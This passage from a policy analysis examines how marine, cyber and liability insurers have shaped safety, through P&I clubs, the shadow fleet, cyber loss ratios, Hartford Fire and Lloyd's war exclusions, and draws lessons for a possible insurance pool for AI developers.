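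To limit moral hazard, the London club can also reduce or reject a claim if the owner didn't take the steps a reasonable uninsured person would have taken. The committee that decides represents the other members, who would otherwise help pay the claim.

The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) makes it hard for a shipowner to escape a bad record by switching clubs. A club that wants to insure another club's ship must first ask for the operator's record, and if the operator refuses to release it, the new club cannot insure the ship. A new club that charges less than the old one may also lose some of its access to the pool, unless the owner committed to the move months before renewal. The European Commission exempted earlier versions of this agreement from competition law in 1985 and 1999, and closed a further review in 2012. An AI pool would need similar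 permission to share safety records and discourage its members from undercutting each other.

### How treaties enforce a private condition

An owner could avoid all this by going without insurance, so governments have made insurance a condition of trade. Treaties on oil pollution, ships' fuel and wreck removal require the owners of most large ships to carry a certificate proving they have cover. Countries that have joined a treaty check the certificates of ships entering their ports, including ships registered in countries that haven't joined. By 2016 the wreck treaty had 29 member states, with just under 60% of the world fleet.

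The treaties require ships to be insured but not classed. However, the clubs insure most of the world's ships and require them to be classed, so an owner who ignores a surveyor's recommendation may lose class, then insurance, and eventually be unable to enter a foreign port. Port officials can also inspect the ship. Fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate these inspections, which gives them a check on flag states that neglect the ships they register.

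Under most conditions of cover, voiding a careless owner's insurance also leaves that owner's victims unpaid. The oil pollution treaty deals with this by letting victims sue the insurer directly. The insurer can't use the owner's breach of the policy's conditions as a reason not to pay them. Its only defence under the policy is that the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the owner.

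This protection applies only up to the treaty's limit on the owner's liability. For larger sums, the insurer can rely on its own rules, and the London club's rules require the owner to pay a claim before the club reimburses it. The club insured the *Prestige*, a tanker that broke up off Spain in November 2002. The treaty limited the owner's liability to about €23 million, but the damage came to well over €1 billion. In 2016 Spain's highest court held the club liable for up to $1 billion. By then, English courts had upheld an arbitration award based on the club's pay-first rule, and the two sides were still in court 20 years after the spill.

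### Whether classification makes ships safer

Ships have become much safer, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, a spill-response body that shipowners fund. Over the same period, governments phased out single-hull tankers, ports began coordinated inspections, and navigation improved. As with American reactors, there was no similar uninsured fleet to compare against.

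Afroze credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety but gives no data for the claim. The clubs' own losses also provide little evidence for it. The UK P&I Club reports that large claims were relatively low in the 2022/23 and 2023/24 policy years, then rose back to roughly the level of 2019 to 2021. The conditions of cover didn't change enough in that time to explain such swings.

The evidence for port inspections is better. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found that an inspection in Sweden reduced the number of defects found at the ship's next inspection by more than half. Some ships would have improved anyway, because owners make repairs between visits, and fewer defects do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, the result suggests that owners respond when an inspector they do not control can detain the ship.

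A classification society is less independent because the shipowner chooses it and pays its fees. A society that orders expensive repairs may lose the ship to a competitor. The Swedish Club acknowledges that the societies with the strictest requirements "may not attract the most registrations". AI auditors who depend on developers' fees would have the same conflict of interest.

The best-known failure of classification involved the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker that the Italian society RINA had kept in class. In December 1999 the ship, its hull weakened by corrosion, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others of a pollution offence, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

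That same year, an American appeals court reached the opposite result over the *Prestige*. Spain had sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had classed the ship, but couldn't show that the bureau had been reckless. Classification societies therefore can't easily predict whether they will have to pay for damage caused by a bad ship they approved. This uncertainty weakens their main financial incentive to be strict with the shipowners who pay their fees.

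Both tankers were insured by clubs in the International Group, which required ships to be classed by an approved society, but this requirement did not prevent either spill. A club can send its own inspector when it doubts a society's work, and it bears part of the loss if the society is wrong. But the clubs cover tens of thousands of ships and rely on the societies for most routine surveys.

### The tankers that left the clubs

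Until 2022, few tankers could operate without the clubs' insurance. In 2011 the clubs covered more than 95% of the world's ocean-going tankers, according to Bardot. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries and the European Union prohibited their companies from insuring or carrying Russian crude sold above a price cap. The clubs had to refuse that business, and much of it moved to what sanctions researchers call the shadow fleet.

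*Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) defines shadow tankers as those with no club insurance and no owner, manager or flag from the G7 and its allies. These ships carried about 16% of Russia's seaborne crude in April 2022. In May 2026 they carried 70% of its seaborne crude but only 27% of its refined oil products. In the tracker's counts for that month, most shadow tankers were old, but so were many of the other ships in the Russian trade.

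| Tankers carrying Russian oil | Number | Share at least 15 years old |
|---|---|---|
| Crude, shadow fleet | 101 | 93% |
| Crude, other ships | 41 | 66% |
| Oil products, shadow fleet | 81 | 91% |
| Oil products, other ships | 113 | 81% |

The difference in age is large for ships carrying crude and modest for those carrying oil products, and age is only a rough guide to a ship's condition. The figures fit the view that ships outside the clubs are more dangerous, but they don't measure accidents.

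At least 44 of the shadow tankers, about 24%, had cover from one of three Russian insurers. *Who's insuring Russia's shadow fleet?* (Wells, 2025) describes an opaque market of domestic and offshore insurers with state-backed reinsurance. A Russian policy might pay out, but a coastal town in Denmark might have great difficulty collecting on it, particularly if the insurer is under sanctions.

It is unclear how many of the remaining ships have no insurance at all. PISM's *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* puts the shadow fleet at more than 700 tankers that lack reliable insurance. This is much higher than the tracker's figure, partly because the tracker counts only ships that carried Russian oil in a single month. A ship with no insurance record may still be insured. The KSE Institute (2025) searched 42 public databases and could identify the liability insurer of only 63.5% of the world's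 tankers.

The refusal did not stop the trade, but owners still seem to prefer Western cover when they can get it. Lin (2026) reports that the share of Russian crude on tankers linked to G7 countries reached its highest level in a year in July 2026, after the price of Russia's main export crude fell below the EU and US caps. Greek operators, who had stayed away while the price was too high, increased their shipments. This suggests that owners are worse off without access to the clubs, though for many the profit from sanctioned oil evidently outweighs that disadvantage.

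The clubs did not choose this refusal, and they have complained about its effects. Ståle Hansen, who runs the Norwegian club Skuld, told S&P Global in 2025 that there was now "a large and growing fleet" without Western insurance. His club loses business to that fleet, but he is also concerned about safety. Once a ship leaves the clubs, they can no longer inspect it, demand repairs or threaten to withdraw cover. If an AI pool refused to insure a profitable activity, it would likewise lose its influence over any developer that found another insurer or could operate without one.

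Several European countries now try to close the gap by checking ships' insurance in the Baltic and the North Sea, and they detained more than a dozen tankers between 2025 and 2026, according to PISM. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* argues that the most efficient remedy is to persuade flag states to require adequate insurance.

That could work with registries that want to keep Western customers, but Russia can also register the tankers itself. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* describes how it began to register more of them as detentions rose and cooperative registries turned ships away. Ships under the Russian flag carried 3% of the shadow fleet's oil in May 2025 and 23% a year later. Under the oil pollution treaty, the flag state certifies a ship's insurance, so for these tankers the Russian government decides whether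 a Russian insurer is good enough.

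## Security requirements in cyber insurance

The experience of cyber insurers is a better guide to insuring AI than that of marine or nuclear insurers. Ships and reactors change slowly enough for inspectors to learn what makes them dangerous, but cyber insurers cover losses from a technology that changes every year and from criminals who adapt to each new defence.

Cyber insurance grew after California passed a law in 2002 that made companies disclose thefts of personal information, which led to class actions against them. The American government later hoped that this insurance would improve security, and in October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market. The department expected insurers to find out which safeguards worked, reward companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any law could. *Why Liability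 and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this didn't happen and that AI insurance will fail in the same way.

### How cyber insurers choose their customers

A company that wants cover usually fills in a long questionnaire about whether it encrypts its data, updates its software regularly and has a plan for responding to an attack. Insurers also ask about multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A truthful answer can still mislead the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts, when an attacker may need only one of them.

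Insurers relied mainly on these answers until ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, produced far more claims than expected. In 2021 insurers raised prices by more than 25% on average in each quarter, according to InsuranceNewsNet. They also often cut limits to between $1 million and $3 million, set lower limits for ransomware, and looked harder at each applicant's security and at the suppliers with access to its systems, according to the *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022) by NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators.

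*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers have broadly agreed to require a few safeguards, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. Insurers also scan policyholders' systems continuously and get information from large cloud providers. An external scan can find a server running outdated software, but it can't show whether anyone would notice a break-in.

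Reinsurers have some influence over insurers' security requirements because they see claims from many insurers. They took roughly 50% to 65% of global cyber premiums in 2022, and the five largest hold about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). A few reinsurers could therefore press for the same safeguards across much of the industry, as an AI pool would.

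### Whether the requirements prevented losses

Companies seem to spend more on security to get insurance. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in a summary for the Geneva Association, cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies said they had done so. The survey came from Sophos, which sells security products, and it measured spending rather than attacks.

Some of the safeguards also work. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied commercial Microsoft accounts that had shown suspicious activity. Accounts with multi-factor authentication were much safer than those without it, and dedicated apps protected them better than codes sent by text message. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes one of those apps, but the result is plausible, since a thief with a stolen password still lacks the code. The study doesn't measure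 how many companies adopted the safeguard because an insurer required it.

A 2025 study by the broker Marsh McLennan came closer to testing the requirements as insurers use them. It compared security self-assessments from thousands of organisations with their claims histories, Computer Weekly reports. The study looked at 12 safeguards that insurers commonly ask about. Companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident, according to Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*. If 100 of every 1,000 companies that didn't rehearse had such an incident, about 87 of every 1,000 that did would have one.

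Even that modest difference may not be due to the rehearsals. A company that rehearses for attacks probably has a better security team than one that doesn't, and the team may prevent incidents in ways the questionnaire doesn't cover. The study also found that a safeguard's effect depended on how thoroughly a company had installed it. Insurance Portal reports that endpoint detection seemed to work best when it covered a high percentage of a company's devices. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about questionnaires, because a company can still say it uses endpoint detection when only half its laptops have it.

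A randomised trial would give stronger evidence of whether a safeguard reduces claims. An insurer could require the safeguard of some applicants, chosen at random, and compare their claims with those of the other applicants, but nobody appears to have done this. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, about Daniel Woods's work at the insurer Coalition, contrasts the study of cyber risk with medicine, where researchers can run controlled trials.

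American insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024, almost 40% more than in 2023, while the number of policies stayed at about 4.4 million. Claims therefore rose from about 0.8 to 1.1 per 100 policies, even though insurers had tightened their security requirements several years earlier. Attackers were more active, so claims might have risen even further without the requirements. Insurers also closed nearly three times as many claims without payment as with one.

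There is somewhat better evidence that insurance limits the damage once an attacker is in. Average ransom payments by Aon's American clients fell by 77% in 2024, which the NAIC report attributes to better safeguards and negotiation. A company with good backups can refuse to pay. This fits the criticism in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) that most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach rather than prevent it. Insurers offer help with prevention, but in one survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, almost a third of respondents didn't know of any free services in their policy.

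Together, these studies make it likely that insurers raised the minimum level of security among their customers, but none shows that the requirements reduced the number of successful attacks. Losses per breach have not fallen. Pain and Romanosky put the median annual loss at nearly $3 million, 15 times what it was 15 years earlier.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

The optimistic view draws heavily on Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), who argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers perform many of the functions of regulators and courts. An insurer has to "assess the distribution of harm and determine the desirability of safety measures", then check claims and work out who caused the harm. It also has a financial reason to do this well because it pays for accidents it fails to prevent.

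Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers seldom go that far. One reason is that rivals can copy their work on prevention. If an insurer spends $5 million finding out which kind of backup best defeats ransomware, its competitors can read the new question on its application form and add it to their own. They get the same reduction in claims without the expense, so they can charge less. The other reason is that excluding a risk usually costs an insurer less than learning how to reduce it.

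Schwarcz and Wolff use the history of cyber insurance to apply this view to AI. Cyber insurers lacked data because companies kept many incidents secret, and attackers changed their methods so often that last year's data might not describe this year's attacks. A thorough inspection of a large company's network was too expensive for an insurer trying to win business in a growing market. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. That kept them solvent, but customers learned that better security would not lower their premiums.

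They expect all this to be worse for AI, because even developers don't agree on how to make their systems safe. They also expect insurers to exclude or cap the largest losses, as cyber insurers do with state-backed attacks. They concede that AI harms, unlike most cyber incidents, can be accidents, which in theory makes them easier to predict. But they think the technology changes too fast for this to help outside narrow uses. They instead propose regulation that makes companies report harms and carry out audits and tests. They restated the argument in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) after California passed a law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but doesn't focus on liability.

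Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about what insurers can achieve, but shares one of their main worries, that fear of lawsuits limits what companies learn from breaches. After a breach, the insurer's lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from giving their findings to the policyholder, because a written report could help someone sue. The policyholder then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff suspect that insurers avoid collecting detailed records for the same reason. Both sides therefore want laws that force companies to disclose more, whatever insurers do.

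### What loss ratios can show

Trout's reply to the pessimists relies largely on loss ratios. An insurer's loss ratio is its claims, here including legal defence costs, divided by its premiums. Trout treats 40% to 60% as the usual target, since the rest of the premium has to cover expenses and profit. The figures below come from the NAIC up to 2021, the American Academy of Actuaries for 2022 to 2024 and AM Best for 2025.

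| Year | Loss ratio, US cyber insurance | Premiums, US insurers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | $1.9 billion |
| 2018 | 35.3% | $2.0 billion |
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.3 billion |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.8 billion |
| 2021 | 66.4% | $4.8 billion |
| 2022 to 2024 | 40% to 50% | $7.1 to $7.3 billion a year |
| 2025 | 53.0% | About $7.5 billion |

In 2017 the destructive NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world and caused about $3 billion of insured losses. That year's cyber loss ratio was 32.4% on $1.9 billion of premiums, which amounts to only about $600 million for all cyber claims. Most of the NotPetya losses must therefore have fallen outside these figures, on other kinds of policy, in other countries or in later years. The drug company Merck, for example, brought its $1.4 billion claim under property policies. Trout takes the low loss ratio as a sign that insurers had priced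 in events like NotPetya, but the ratio must exclude most of those losses. It is also below his target range, which he says suggests overpricing.

Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when employees suddenly began working from home and criminals exploited the confusion. This probably explains part of the losses, but the loss ratio had already risen nine points in 2019.

The fall in American cyber insurers' loss ratio in 2022 could have come entirely from higher prices. Premiums rose by 50.5% and the number of policies by only 4.4%, so the average premium per policy rose by about 44%. If claims per policy had not changed, the loss ratio would have dropped from 66.4% to about 46%, which is within the range that insurers reported. An Aon report summarised in *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* attributes an especially large drop among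 large policyholders to higher premiums per policy. NAIC gives some credit to stricter selection and to better security among policyholders. Both may well have contributed, but the loss ratio doesn't distinguish their effects from those of higher prices.

The loss ratio also can't show whether insurers charge each company the right amount. Suppose an insurer covers 100 careful companies, which each cost it an average of $10,000 a year in claims, and 100 careless ones, which each cost it $30,000. If it charges every company $40,000, it collects $8 million, pays out $4 million and has a loss ratio of 50%. A careless company that spent $5,000 a year to become careful would save the insurer $20,000 a year, but its own premium would stay the same. If the insurer instead charged careful companies $20,000 and careless ones $60,000, its loss ratio would still be 50%, but the same improvement would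 cut the company's premium by $40,000 a year. Schwarcz and Wolff think the real market is closer to the first case. Trout concedes that loss ratios for the whole market are weak evidence of how insurers price individual policies.

Loss ratios vary widely between insurers, from 9% to 96% among the 20 largest American groups in 2024. Trout and colleagues argue in an AIUC-led paper that the safeguards insurers require explain part of such gaps. The ranking changed a lot between 2021 and 2024, which suggests that luck and the mix of customers also explain a good deal. Berkshire Hathaway went from the lowest ratio of the top 20 (−0.5%) to the third highest (86%) over that period, while AIG fell from the highest (131%) to 49%.

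Harm can also grow while the loss ratio stays good. If attacks double and insurers double their premiums, the ratio stays the same. If insurers exclude a kind of attack, the ratio improves and the victims pay for the damage. Ransomware attacks were estimated to have set a record for the third year in a row in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates*, yet cyber insurance remained profitable.

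Trout has a better argument that doesn't depend on precise pricing. Even a premium based only on size and industry rises when a company does more of the risky activity, so it can discourage growth that isn't worth the danger. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a safeguard, whatever they charge other companies, as they have done with multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff's point about pricing doesn't apply to such requirements, but their doubts about checking compliance do.

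Competition may now be weakening insurers' position, since an insurer that cuts prices to keep customers may also hesitate to impose an unpopular security requirement. Prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims Hit Loss* (2026). Insurers raised prices at once during the ransomware surge, but an AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that price cuts are now accelerating even as loss ratios rise. The 2025 loss ratio could still get worse, because third-party claims are growing and take longer to settle.

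### What would carry over to AI developers

The average premium for a main cyber policy is $2,287, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*. A $5,000 inspection would use up more than two years of premiums, so insurers have to rely on questionnaires and automated scans. If a frontier AI developer paid $20 million a year for catastrophe cover, its insurer could spend $1 million on specialists to examine the developer's systems and still have 95% of the premium left. The cost of inspection is therefore mainly a problem for small policies. For large ones, finding specialists who don't already work for the developers could be harder than paying them.

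Pricing by revenue and industry would also work less well for developers. All of them are in the same industry, so only revenue would distinguish them, and the safest developer might be the largest. A pool would have to judge their safety in some other way or charge premiums that had little to do with it. The effect on activity that Trout hopes for may also be weak. If a new model earns $10 billion a year, a resulting $50 million rise in the developer's premium is unlikely to delay its release.

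Abraham and Schwarcz's point about copying matters less for a pool, because its members would share both the cost of research and the savings. Their point about exclusions applies fully, since a pool can exclude a risk as easily as a single insurer can. Accumulation risk also gives an AI pool at least as much reason as cyber insurers have to exclude or cap losses.

Developers would also produce too few claims for insurers to learn from. Marsh McLennan could compare thousands of companies, but still couldn't properly compare its 2025 results with those of 2023 because so much had changed. A pool with ten developers might go years without a large claim, so it would have to rely on tests and near misses. Trout thinks this is feasible because a working AI system, unlike a reactor, is cheap to attack as a test.

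The success of multi-factor authentication as an insurance requirement carries over only partly to AI. It is cheap, well understood and useful to almost any company, including an AI developer protecting its models from theft, but no comparably simple safeguard stops a model from behaving dangerously. Requirements also need regular review. Aon's *Tackling Ransomware* advises insurers and their clients to keep checking whether even endpoint detection remains effective.

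Large companies' cyber losses would be the most relevant evidence, but they are the least well documented. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) collected 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, and only 2% came from companies with revenues of $2 billion or more. Among those companies, 24% of claims reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% among smaller firms. According to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026), the average claim size has been stable among small and medium-sized firms and has risen most among the largest accounts.

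Many large companies don't appear in the market's figures. AM Best's Fred Eslami says in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that companies with sophisticated security have for several years moved some or all of their cyber risk into captive insurers they own. Outside insurers lose some of their safest customers and any influence over how those companies manage security. Frontier developers could do the same if they disliked a pool's conditions, which is why Trout would not accept a captive owned by a single developer as meeting a legal duty to insure.

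## When insurers agree not to cover an activity

Insurers that jointly refuse to cover a dangerous activity have much more influence over it than one insurer acting alone, because customers can't buy cover elsewhere. But they risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on what they will sell. Nineteen American states accused insurers of making such an agreement about pollution cover in the 1980s, and state officials raised similar objections to an insurers' climate alliance in 2023. Lloyd's of London used its authority over its own market to restrict cover for state-backed cyberattacks without asking rivals to agree.

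### How reinsurers changed American liability policies

In the early 1980s, most general liability policies in the United States used standard wording from ISO, which was then an association of about 1,400 insurers and later drafted the AI exclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993) recounts how some of those insurers tried to change the wording, as alleged in complaints by states and many private plaintiffs. The insurers wanted the case dismissed before trial, so the Court had to assume the allegations were true and never decided whether they were.

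ISO's new wording for 1984 still covered sudden pollution. ISO offered a traditional policy, which paid for injuries that happened during the policy year, whenever the victim sued, and a policy that paid only for claims made during the year, with no cut-off date for older incidents. Hartford Fire, a large insurer, wanted ISO to drop the traditional policy and add a cut-off date to the other. It also wanted pollution cover removed and legal costs counted against the policy limit.

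ISO's committees voted these changes down, so Hartford went to the reinsurers. In March 1984 it persuaded General Re, the largest American reinsurer, to take up the matter. The American reinsurers' trade association then told ISO that its members would not reinsure policies on the new wording. Hartford, Allstate, Aetna and CIGNA encouraged London reinsurers to refuse as well.

Few insurers could ignore such a threat. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $2 million on any one customer, but its customers want $10 million of cover, so it reinsures the other $8 million. If every reinsurer rejects policies that cover pollution, the insurer can stop covering pollution, cut its limit to $2 million, or risk the full $10 million itself. Most would stop covering pollution. The reinsurers don't have to persuade the public or a regulator, or deal with the businesses that lose cover.

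ISO gave the reinsurers much of what they wanted. It excluded all pollution from its new policies and added the cut-off date, but kept the traditional kind of policy and rejected the change on legal costs. It then stopped supplying data and advisory prices for its 1973 wording, which most members could not afford to use without them. Its current AI exclusions are much less coercive, because they are optional and insurers can keep selling the ordinary policy.

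The London reinsurers also agreed among themselves to exclude pollution from all their reinsurance of North American liability risks. They may have had good reasons of their own. General liability premiums roughly tripled between 1984 and 1987, and researchers have attributed the rise to lawsuits, falling interest rates and a shortage of reinsurance, as well as collusion. But the complaints alleged that the four insurers wanted to stop competitors from selling cover that they did not want to sell themselves.

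### What counts as a boycott

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts "the business of insurance" from federal competition law where state law regulates it, but the exemption does not cover any agreement to boycott, coerce or intimidate. The pollution case therefore depended largely on whether the reinsurers had organised a boycott.

Justice Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, defined "boycott" narrowly, as a refusal to deal that uses unrelated transactions as leverage. His example was Captain Charles Boycott, a land agent in Ireland whose tenants wanted lower rents in 1880. If the tenants had only refused to renew their leases until he reduced the rent, they would have been agreeing among themselves on terms, which is not a boycott under this definition. Their refusal became a boycott because they also refused to sell him food, which had nothing to do with the leases.

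Under this test, reinsurers may jointly reject a policy's wording without it being a boycott, because the wording determines which losses they will share. It becomes a boycott if they refuse to reinsure an insurer's unrelated policies to make it change that wording. The complaints alleged that some reinsurers had threatened to do this, which was enough for most of the claims to continue.

The other four justices thought the test would allow too much. Justice Souter pointed out that reinsurers could call almost any business related, for instance by arguing that one risky policy made the insurer more likely to go bankrupt.

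The test would give an AI pool some freedom but limit how much pressure the pool could put on a developer. The examples below are invented and assume that state law regulates the insurance.

| Joint decision by insurers | Probable result under Scalia's test |
|---|---|
| No liability cover for a developer's autonomous agents until it adds a safeguard | Agreement on terms, so exempt |
| No fire insurance for its offices until it adds the safeguard | Boycott |
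| No cyber insurance until it adds the safeguard | Unclear, since the agents might cause a cyber loss |
| No reinsurance of any kind for an insurer that covers the agents | Boycott, unless the agents make its other business riskier to reinsure |

Insurers also can't avoid American law by making the agreement abroad. The British reinsurers argued that their conduct was lawful in London, and the British government supported them. A different majority of five held that American competition law applies to conduct abroad that was meant to have a substantial effect in the United States and did have one. British law allowed the agreement but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws, and the majority therefore saw no conflict. Scalia dissented, calling this reasoning "breathtakingly broad" and predicting needless disputes with America's closest trading partners.

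If insurers in London or Zurich agreed not to insure American AI developers, their agreement would almost certainly meet the majority's test. It would be no defence that a British or Swiss regulator had permitted the agreement. The insurers might have a defence if the regulator had ordered it, because they could then be unable to comply with both the order and American law.

### Lloyd's and state-backed cyberattacks

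Insurers have long excluded war, but the NotPetya malware showed that their old wording might not exclude cyberattacks. The malware spread in June 2017 through an update to accounting software and infected 40,000 of the drug company Merck's computers, according to Crowell & Moring's *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023). Merck's insurers refused to pay its $1.4 billion claim, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government, and Merck sued them in 2018.

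A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in a decision made public in January 2022, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, when eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million. The appeals court held that the war exclusion requires military action (Carrier Management, 2023). It said that applying the exclusion to an attack on a company outside any conflict would stretch "the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer limit" (quoted in Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*).

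Merck and its insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's highest court was due to hear the case. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The settlement avoided a ruling that could have set a national precedent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024).

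Lloyd's had acted well before the case ended. It is a marketplace in which separate groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance under common rules. In August 2022 it told them that, from 31 March 2023, every standalone cyber policy must exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). The rule would not have changed Merck's case, because Merck had claimed under property policies, but it applied to the policies most likely to cover the next attack of the same kind.

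The reason was accumulation risk. In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), the chief underwriting officer of Lloyd's explains that states may design attacks to disrupt other states, which could cause failures across a whole economy. She accepts that many state-backed attacks are smaller and that other events could be as large.

Syndicates could choose among several clauses, which differ in how much they exclude. The table applies four of them to invented attacks by country A. In the last two columns, the attack cripples country B and spreads to a policyholder in country C.

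| Clause | Peacetime attack on one company | Peacetime attack on B, loss in C | Attack during a war between A and B, loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Type 2 | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Type 3 | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Type 4 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Lloyd's decided that Type 4 left syndicates with too much risk and banned it from January 2025. Syndicates may still cover wartime attacks if they say so clearly, for example in a separate product, so Lloyd's was mainly trying to stop them from covering these attacks without measuring the risk. An AI pool could do the same by excluding an activity from its ordinary policy and selling separate cover for it once members knew how much they could lose.

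Any of these clauses can lead to a dispute over who launched an attack. King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions* warns that if no government blames a state, the insurer must prove the state's involvement. A government may take months to reach a conclusion, or have diplomatic reasons not to publish it. The attackers may also be criminals who work for a state only some of the time. Even when governments do blame a state, the insurer may still lose. In the Merck case, governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack, but the insurers lost over the meaning of their exclusion.

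An AI exclusion would be easier to apply if it depended on something the developer had done, such as releasing a model without a required test, than if insurers had to prove who was directing an AI agent during an attack.

The rule put syndicates at a competitive disadvantage because insurers outside Lloyd's did not have to follow it. Some syndicates complained about this, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the exclusion, but insurers have since adopted many different versions, as Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* notes. The change was slow even within Lloyd's. Lloyd's temporarily allowed some syndicates to use clauses that broke the rule, and it waited until May 2024 to set a firm date, 1 July, after which new policies could not use any other non-compliant wording.

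### The climate alliance that lost its members

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance had no such authority over its members. The United Nations convened it in July 2021, according to the *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme* (UNEP). The law firm Debevoise's *Net Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023) dates the launch to November 2021, but UNEP ran the alliance and is the better source.

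Members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions connected with their insurance business to net zero by 2050. They did not jointly refuse to insure oil or coal. UNEP said each member acted "unilaterally and independently", and Lin reports that members pledged to work with high-emission clients to reduce emissions. But an insurer serious about the target would eventually have to turn some of those clients away or persuade them to change, and it would know that its largest competitors had made the same promise.

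On 15 May 2023, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's 30 members, asking for documents and questioning whether its requirements complied with competition law. Munich Re, a founding member, had already left at the end of March, citing the same legal risk. More than a dozen others left within three weeks of the letter. By the time Allianz announced its departure on 25 May, five of the eight founders had left, according to McGuireWoods' *State Attorneys General Activity on the Rise*. Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose* reports that only 11 of the 30 members remained in the end.

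No court had found the alliance unlawful when the members left, and the federal competition authorities had taken no position when most of them did. The officials also objected to the alliance's purpose, which the Utah Attorney General (2023), who led the effort, called an "activist climate agenda". Insurers with large American businesses would have faced investigations and perhaps lawsuits if they had stayed, and they could pursue their own climate targets outside the alliance.

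Insurers would have a stronger commercial reason for jointly refusing to cover a dangerous AI activity, because a single accident could cost them a lot. That reason might help them defend the agreement in court, but it would not protect them from an investigation. A pool that depended on a few large reinsurers would be in serious trouble if two or three of them left as soon as an official letter arrived.

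UNEP closed the alliance on 25 April 2024 and replaced it with the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero. According to UNEP's *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (2024), the forum develops voluntary targets and expects to publish its work. It began with 19 insurers and reinsurers, and 16 insurance supervisors advise it through a separate group. Its legal team includes competition lawyers from three international firms.

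These precautions did not bring back most of the large insurers. Dowding (2024), in *UN launches new net-zero insurance forum to replace NZIA*, noted that key companies were still absent. Insurance Insider had named Munich Re, Allianz, Aviva, Axa, Scor, Swiss Re and Zurich among those that left the alliance. Of these seven, only Aviva was a founding participant in the forum.

### American law on an AI pool

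The exemption for state-regulated insurance would help an AI pool, but it might not cover everything the pool did. Courts consider whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only the insurance industry. The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to exempt an insurer's agreement with pharmacies on the price of prescription drugs. An AI pool's agreement with outside safety auditors on their fees could also fall outside the exemption, even if the agreements among its insurers were exempt.

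The exemption may not protect a pool's foreign members. The justices unanimously held that American insurers don't lose the exemption by acting with foreign reinsurers. But they left open whether state law regulates foreign reinsurers, and the appeals court had held that it does not. If the appeals court was right, the foreign members of a pool could be liable for an agreement that is exempt for the American ones. Scalia's distinction between a boycott and an agreement on terms would not help them, because either can be unlawful without the exemption.

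### European law since 2017

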